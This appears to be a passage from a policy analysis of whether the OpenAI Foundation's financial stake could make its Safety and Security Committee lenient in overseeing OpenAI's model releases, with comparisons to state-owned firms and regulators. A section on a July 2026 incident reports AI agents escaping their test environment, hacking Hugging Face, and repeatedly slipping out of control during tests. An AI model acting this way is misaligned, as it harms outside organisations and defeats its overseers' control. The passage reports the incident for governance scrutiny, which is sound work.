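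If the testimony is accurate, it rules out the simplest form of leniency, in which an overseer never uses its power. It doesn't show how strict the committee is, because that depends on how many models needed a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the committee reviews 20 models and six need more safety work, but delaying four of the six would be very expensive for the company. An overseer with no stake asks for all six delays, while one that worries about the value of its shares asks only for the two inexpensive ones. If only those two models had needed more work, both overseers would have asked for two delays. Outsiders who see two delays therefore can't tell whether the overseer was lenient or the company was careful enough that only two models needed more work.

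The lack of pushback is just as hard to interpret. The company may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work, at a trial where having an active overseer helped OpenAI.

Konisky and Teodoro could compare thousands of public and private facilities, but the Foundation oversees a single company. The closest comparison would be between the committee's record before the October 2025 restructuring and its record since. The committee already existed under the old structure, when the nonprofit held about 2% of OpenAI's equity and a right to any profits above the caps on investors' returns. The restructuring replaced these with a 26% stake and a warrant. Not For Private Gain lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers, so one or both delays may have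 happened before the Foundation had its present stake. Even with the dates, the comparison would be rough, because the models were also becoming more capable.

### Doubts about staff and directors

The members of the SSC are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

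The agreements with the Attorneys General require the company to give the Foundation, at no cost, the people and resources it reasonably needs, under a contract that isn't public. The committee may therefore be relying on the company's own safety staff. That would give the committee expertise but make it dependent on the people whose work it reviews. Norway's oil safety regulator had its own experts and still missed problems at the Mongstad refinery that Equinor already knew about.

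Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the same trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain considers this hard to reconcile with the Foundation's duty to oversee safety, but Taylor may only have meant that the nonprofit does no research.

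The coalition also had doubts about the directors. David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

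*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, lists further ties. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. D'Angelo, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman all personally held shares in Cerebras.

A director's outside business ties could make them stricter or more lenient with OpenAI. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want new versions quickly, but it would also suffer if they were unsafe. These ties also make it harder to isolate the effect of the Foundation's shares, because any leniency by the board might come from a director's business interests instead.

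OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* presents the Foundation as controlling the company and says that both have the same mission. This suggests a possible defence of overlapping boards, since a director who sits on both would pursue the same purpose on each. The defence works best for safety decisions, where the company's directors must consider only the mission. On other matters they can also consider what shareholders want, so a director might have reason to decide differently on each board.

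### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI named Paul Christiano as the second Foundation-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

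Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The announcement says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals apparently apply to his government work, since that is his government title and he would have almost nothing to do on the SSC if they applied there.

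A board that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen Christiano. When he joined, he wrote in a post that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near future. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could do a lot to lower it. Сизов (2026) quotes the post in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report.

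*OpenAI Report Card* suspects that Christiano's appointment to the committee was a publicity move, because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. Even if it was, he is now a member.

All of the Foundation's 11 directors except Kolter and Christiano still sit on both boards, so any other members of the SSC must also be directors of the company whose models they review. The two cannot outvote the other nine on the full board, but they may have much more influence on a small committee.

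### The SSC and the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Related problems had begun weeks earlier, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. As of early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents, according to Сизов. OpenAI had not replied when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

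The SSC oversees development as well as releases, so what it knew about testing matters. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If the committee heard about only a few of these cases, it oversaw releases while knowing little about an important part of the company's safety record.

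The incident does not by itself show that the Foundation was lenient. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and neither company has a charity that both owns its shares and oversees its safety. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these. But a difference in accidents, like a compliance gap, may have causes other than the strictness of oversight, such as how the companies run their tests.

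OpenAI released its Astra model in early September, less than two months after disclosing the incident, according to Сизов. The SSC presumably approved the release or chose not to stop it. OpenAI had classed Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, a level for which its safety framework did not yet specify safeguards. In August, it had paused some of Astra's training and testing and promised to update the framework. Shortly before the release, it had still not updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain.

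The committee could have held Astra back until the company updated the framework, but it may have judged that the company's new precautions, including stricter test environments and more monitoring, were enough. Determining whether it did would require knowing what the committee asked for and what it learned from the investigation.

### The Foundation's shares

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI has become more valuable, although its percentage of the company has probably fallen. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that, if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% but was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion five months earlier.

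That same month, the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. A 1% fall in the value of its shares would cost it nearly twice that minimum, so it has a large financial interest in the company's decisions. But a charity that spends so little of its wealth could absorb such a loss without cutting its grants, so the loss might not worry its directors much.

Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the Foundation's warrant might bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releases. The warrant sets a deadline for a tenfold rise in the share value, which could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. At the October 2025 share price, the company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would make it worth about $5 trillion, not counting any new shares.

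OpenAI is also preparing for a stock market listing. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In August, its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would give the Foundation's shares a daily market price, so its directors could see within hours how investors reacted to a delayed model. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to appoint directors and the SSC's contractual rights would survive the listing.

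The US government may join the Foundation as an owner with a role in overseeing OpenAI's safety. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies give the government a 5% stake. The government would then own part of the companies whose models it evaluates, much as it owned part of General Motors while regulating the safety of its cars. As of September, OpenAI had not said whether any of the shares would come from the Foundation.

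### The first report on the mission

The company's agreements with the Attorneys General require it to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since.

The coalition wanted the report to explain which decisions count as "safety and security," disclose when the SSC had required changes or delays, and give specific figures on the committee's staff and funding. These details would make it much easier to judge the committee, but they would come from the company the committee oversees, because the company writes the report.

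Not For Private Gain also graded OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the agreements. The table counts the grades as of September.

| Grade | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors; the SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC has a contractual right of approval; leaders meet the Attorneys General regularly |
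| Partially compliant | 1 | The company reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions; the company provides enough staff and resources |
| To be determined | 2 | The Foundation names a second Foundation-only director; the company publishes a mission report |

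The coalition found no commitment that OpenAI had clearly broken. Its most common grade was "presumed compliant", which usually meant the coalition had seen no sign of a breach but had little evidence either way. OpenAI has since named the second Foundation-only director.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring in October 2025 and said he had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta later subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity risks, including the Hugging Face incident, according to Law360's *Calif.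 AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices the state considers dangerous, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

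On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If their findings reach the SSC, it could have a source of information other than the company's own staff.

The complaint also names the Foundation as a defendant, but it calls the Foundation and the company together "OpenAI", so its opening allegations do not separate the Foundation's conduct from the company's. The laws cited on its first page concern unfair business practices and public nuisance, not the duties of a charity's directors. The Foundation's presence in the case is therefore weak evidence that it neglected its oversight, especially as no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

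Like a fine on a city utility, a financial penalty could hurt the public that Bonta is supposed to protect. If the company gives up profits, the Foundation's shares may lose value, leaving the Foundation less to spend on charitable work. A court order to test models more safely could also cost the company money, but it would make the public safer.

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, said at the time of the restructuring that her office was willing to go to court for the public. The agreements entitle the Attorneys General to meet senior company executives at least quarterly and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. According to Not For Private Gain, nothing about these meetings was public as of September. The Attorneys General may therefore have pressed the Foundation in private.

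In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI, Stan reported. By November, at least eight states had sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press. These cases may reveal safety problems but are less likely to show how the Foundation responded to them.

California's suit could reveal more about the SSC. The public learned of the committee's two requests for delays because Kolter had to testify in court in Musk's lawsuit. If Bonta's case reaches discovery, his lawyers could request the committee's minutes and find out what it knew before July.

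## What carries over from governments to foundations

Too little is public about the OpenAI Foundation's decisions to judge from them alone whether it is lenient toward its company. The record of governments can provide some of the missing evidence, but only where a foundation resembles a government. The Foundation depends on its company more than most states depend on any firm, and it has a stricter legal duty on safety. It also lacks most of the political ties that lead governments to protect their firms.

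### How much depends on one company

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost everything the Foundation owns is therefore a claim on one company. The values are estimates because OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, a point The Fletcher School at Tufts University made about an earlier figure.

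The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $200 billion in September 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the stake's paper value by about $2 billion. That is 49 times the $41 million the Foundation gave away in 2025. It is also twice the $1 billion in grants that the Foundation approved over eight months of 2026, of which it has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

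When OpenAI's value falls by 1%, the Foundation loses about 1% of its wealth. Few governments depend so heavily on one firm. Saudi Arabia comes closest among large economies. According to its finance ministry, oil supplied about 60% of government revenue in 2024, nearly all of it through taxes, royalties and dividends from Saudi Aramco, the national oil company. A 1% fall in Aramco's payments would therefore reduce government revenue by about 0.6%. Sweden has a more diversified economy, and its yearly dividend from Vattenfall is usually well under 1% of central government revenue, so a 1% fall in that dividend would reduce revenue by less than 0.01%.

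However, the Foundation's stake is wealth rather than revenue, which makes the Foundation look less dependent. Saudi Arabia needs its oil money this year to pay salaries, while the Foundation has no plans to spend most of its stake soon. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes that spending as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. If the stake is worth $200 billion, OpenAI would have to lose seven-eighths of its value before the stake could no longer cover the full commitment.

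How much this concentration encourages leniency therefore depends on how the directors think about the money. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If the Foundation still owns about 22% of the company, the cut lowers the paper value of its stake by about $33 billion, which is more than it has pledged to give away. A director who thinks only of current grants might ignore that drop, but one who sees the whole stake as money for future medical research might try hard to avoid it, and so have a charitable motive for leniency.

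The rights to more shares add a different incentive, which is to take risks. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, they pay out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and they pay more the further the price has risen. In a hypothetical case, the shares start at $10, so the rights pay out above $100. A cautious strategy is certain to bring the price to $90, while a risky one has an even chance of bringing it to $180 or to nothing. The average is $90 either way, but the rights can pay out only under the risky strategy.

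Governments usually hold ordinary shares, which give an owner no reason to prefer a gamble. The Foundation holds rights that do, so it is somewhat more likely to be lenient, especially toward unlikely disasters that could ruin the company. But if the payout from those rights depends on the share price after 15 years, releasing a model a month early raises it only if the early release gives the company a lasting advantage. That weakens Not For Private Gain's argument that the rights reward speed.

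### Power over the company

Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors, a power that India's central bank lacked over state banks. On paper, this gives the Foundation about as much control as a government has over a firm it owns, and should make the Foundation less likely to be lenient than an ordinary regulator.

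It would be harder for the Foundation than for a government to use this power. A minister who dismisses the head of a state oil company keeps his own job, but nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove their colleagues or themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors at the time as largely deferring to Sam Altman, the chief executive. An earlier board of the nonprofit dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. A foundation can thus face pressure from its company's employees much like the political pressure that voters put on a regulator.

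The Foundation's ordinary shares help it keep the directors it appoints. Other shareholders can remove directors, within limits, but they need two-thirds of all votes. At the time of the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's consent would have required about 90% of the votes held by other shareholders. With the Foundation's stake at 22%, it requires about 85%. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would require 67%.

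The Foundation also has better access to information than most regulators. The SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the board. The Foundation can ask for free access to OpenAI's research, models and employees, and if the two sides disagree about what it reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides under the memorandum. This access should make leniency less likely, since the committee does not have to wait for an inspection to learn about a hazard.

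OpenAI can tell its Foundation only what it knows itself. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and that its software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running during the tests involved. The Foundation is also less likely to use its right to settle disputes over access because the two boards overlap, so mostly the same people would be on both sides.

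A government that sells a firm can still regulate it, because its powers come from the law. Similarly, the Foundation could sell ordinary shares to reduce its conflict of interest without giving up the SSC's powers, since its control comes from its Class N stock. It must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights, but the memorandum does not list a sale of ordinary shares among the events that require notice. Selling would be easier after a stock market listing, although the Foundation would lose some of its protection against other shareholders' votes. Leniency should become less likely after a sale, but the prospect of selling might encourage it beforehand.

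### Duties and outside checks

The memorandum requires the SSC's members, as well as the company's directors, to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. None of the state owners discussed earlier was under a comparable rule. If the members follow the memorandum's rule, the Foundation's stake has no influence on their decisions, as if s were zero in the earlier inequality.

The mission is broader than safety, however. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. A director could argue in good faith that delaying a model that helps doctors would not benefit humanity. Unlike Linda Keen, who thought her mandate in the NRU dispute covered only safety, the SSC's members can weigh the benefits of a release. This may prevent excessive caution, but it also gives a lenient member a respectable reason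 to approve almost anything.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because a prosecutor would need evidence that a director had considered the share price, and directors rarely write such things down. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying. The company's directors may therefore be free to consider shareholders' interests when OpenAI tries to influence safety laws, and the duty could fail to cover leniency that results from a weak rule.

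Governments answer to voters, who may punish them for higher bills as well as for accidents. The Foundation faces neither threat, so it could be more lenient than a government or less. It answers mainly to the Attorneys General, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the California memorandum. The Attorney General can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control and similar transactions. But no public auditor routinely examines the SSC's work the way auditors in Norway and Northern Ireland examined their regulators', which makes leniency easier to hide.

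Other regulators can make up for some of this. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. A California law, SB 53, also lets the state penalise OpenAI if the company breaks the safety framework it published to comply with that law.

The threat of a fine should give the Foundation a stronger financial reason to be strict than it gives a state owner. Unlike the Norwegian state in the Mongstad case, the Foundation would not collect the fine. If OpenAI had to pay $1 billion, a 22% owner would bear about $220 million of it.

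According to Not For Private Gain, the framework for SB 53 has a large gap because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases outside the company. The July incident happened during internal testing. The SSC's authority extends to model development, so the SSC may be the most important check on the work that outside regulators see least.

### Where the analogy fails

Regulators are lenient with public bodies in large part because those bodies have political allies and because regulators are reluctant to fine the public. Neither reason applies to the Foundation, which does not answer to voters and cannot fine anyone. American regulators fine public power plants and hospitals less often than private ones, but that is a poor guide to how often the SSC will stop a release.

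The studies of European telephone companies and Chinese banks are more relevant because those governments had a financial interest in the firms. But they also had political ties to them, and none of the studies covers an owner-regulator with only a financial tie. The Foundation's financial interest could have a smaller effect than these results imply, or a larger one because the Foundation depends so much on a single company.

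The Foundation also lacks a state's legal powers to write rules for the industry, search offices and prosecute people, and it has authority over only one company. A government can order every reactor operator to install the same pump, so none loses customers to a less careful rival. If the SSC delays a model, another company may release one with the same dangers. The delay then hurts OpenAI more and protects the public less, so a committee that allows a release may simply doubt that waiting would help.

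OpenAI's Charter, a published statement of its principles, addresses one version of this problem by committing the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. But Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

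### Whether a stake can improve oversight

OpenAI presents the proposed stake as a way to fund the mission. In a statement, it said the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company and allow the nonprofit to reach historic levels of community impact, while the mission continued to guide safety decisions. A rich foundation could hire its own experts and pay for research that the company has little reason to fund.

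A better argument for the stake is that it gives the Foundation a reason to think long-term. An investor who plans to sell soon after a listing may want a quick release, while the Foundation will probably own shares for many years. Suppose delaying a release by a month would lower OpenAI's value by 0.5% but avoid a 5% chance of a scandal that would lower it by 30%. With a $200 billion stake, the Foundation would lose $1 billion from the delay but avoid an expected loss of $3 billion. Even an overseer that cared only about money would order the delay. In China, too, controlling shareholders of state companies had stronger reasons to punish fraud once they could trade their shares.

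The best reply is that the Foundation could have these benefits without owning much of OpenAI. It would keep its Class N stock, and a diversified endowment could pay for the same experts. Lack of money also does not seem to have kept it from hiring them, since Not For Private Gain found no sign of such staff even when the stake was worth close to $200 billion. The Foundation's votes help protect directors from other shareholders, but the company's charter could do the same by giving the Class N holder sole power to remove directors.

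The long-term argument is also weakest for the worst accidents, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and they might lose nothing from a harm that never affects the share price. A stake can give the Foundation a reason to prevent scandals, which other long-term investors also want to avoid, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe. Preventing catastrophes is the main purpose of having a safety committee with no duty to investors.

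### Five predictions

When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Evidence from governments suggests five patterns to look for at the Foundation. Testing them would require a record of when someone first raised each concern, what the company's staff or outside assessors recommended, what the SSC ordered, and what the measure cost. Little of this is public, but court cases or OpenAI's reports on its mission could reveal some of it.

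If the Foundation is lenient, it will probably order late or mild measures more often than it openly refuses to act. American regulators opened cases against public power plants and hospitals about as readily as against private ones, but were less likely to fine the public ones. Norway's oil safety regulator ordered repairs without checking properly that companies had made them. Support for the prediction is moderate, since similar behaviour appears in different countries and industries, but most of the American regulators owned no part of the firms. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays fits the prediction, but would also fit a strict committee. Minutes showing that the SSC had flatly rejected its advisers' warnings would count against the prediction, as would a habit of ordering expensive measures promptly.

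The Foundation may also become more lenient before a share sale or listing, when a delay could lower the price investors will pay. Support for this prediction is weak because it follows from the financial motive, but no study here compares safety enforcement before and after a sale. A scandal just before a listing would also be costly, so the Foundation might instead become stricter about hazards that investors could easily notice. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. An expensive safety delay in the preceding months would be evidence against the prediction, as would the SSC intervening as often, and at as high a cost to the company, before the listing as after it, on models with similar risks.

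Formal independence should reduce leniency. In Europe, legal protections for telephone regulators were associated with a smaller advantage for state-owned companies. The support is moderate for telephone prices but weak for safety, because Canada's government removed the head of a formally separate nuclear regulator after a dispute. The memorandum says, that within a year, "at least one current" director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer, Christiano, so the number of directors on both boards did not fall. The prediction would be weaker if more Foundation-only directors joined the SSC and its decisions on costly measures stayed the same, unless the committee was already strict.

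Weak staffing may matter as much as the directors' motives. The ten-country study of oil industries found that separating functions worked best where institutions were already capable, and Chinese bank supervisors imposed more penalties after decisions moved closer to the people with local knowledge. This is moderate evidence that expertise matters, but weak evidence that it matters as much as motive, because neither study compared the two. The four outside organisations that began assessing OpenAI's models in November 2026 could provide a test if the SSC receives their findings. If they report serious new problems and the committee still orders no more than before, the directors' motives are probably a bigger obstacle than their lack of information.

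Finally, an owner that also regulates should be more lenient when its stake is larger and when the safety measure costs more. Chinese supervisors penalised banks less often when local governments owned more of them, and European telephone companies with larger state stakes tended to charge higher interconnection rates. The evidence is weak to moderate, because the Chinese result is only marginally significant in one of its main tests and political ties may explain part of both results. If the Foundation sells most of its ordinary shares after a listing and invests the money elsewhere, it should become more willing to order expensive delays. It would count against the prediction if the Foundation became no more willing after such a sale, or if it had repeatedly made costly interventions while nearly all of its wealth was still in OpenAI.
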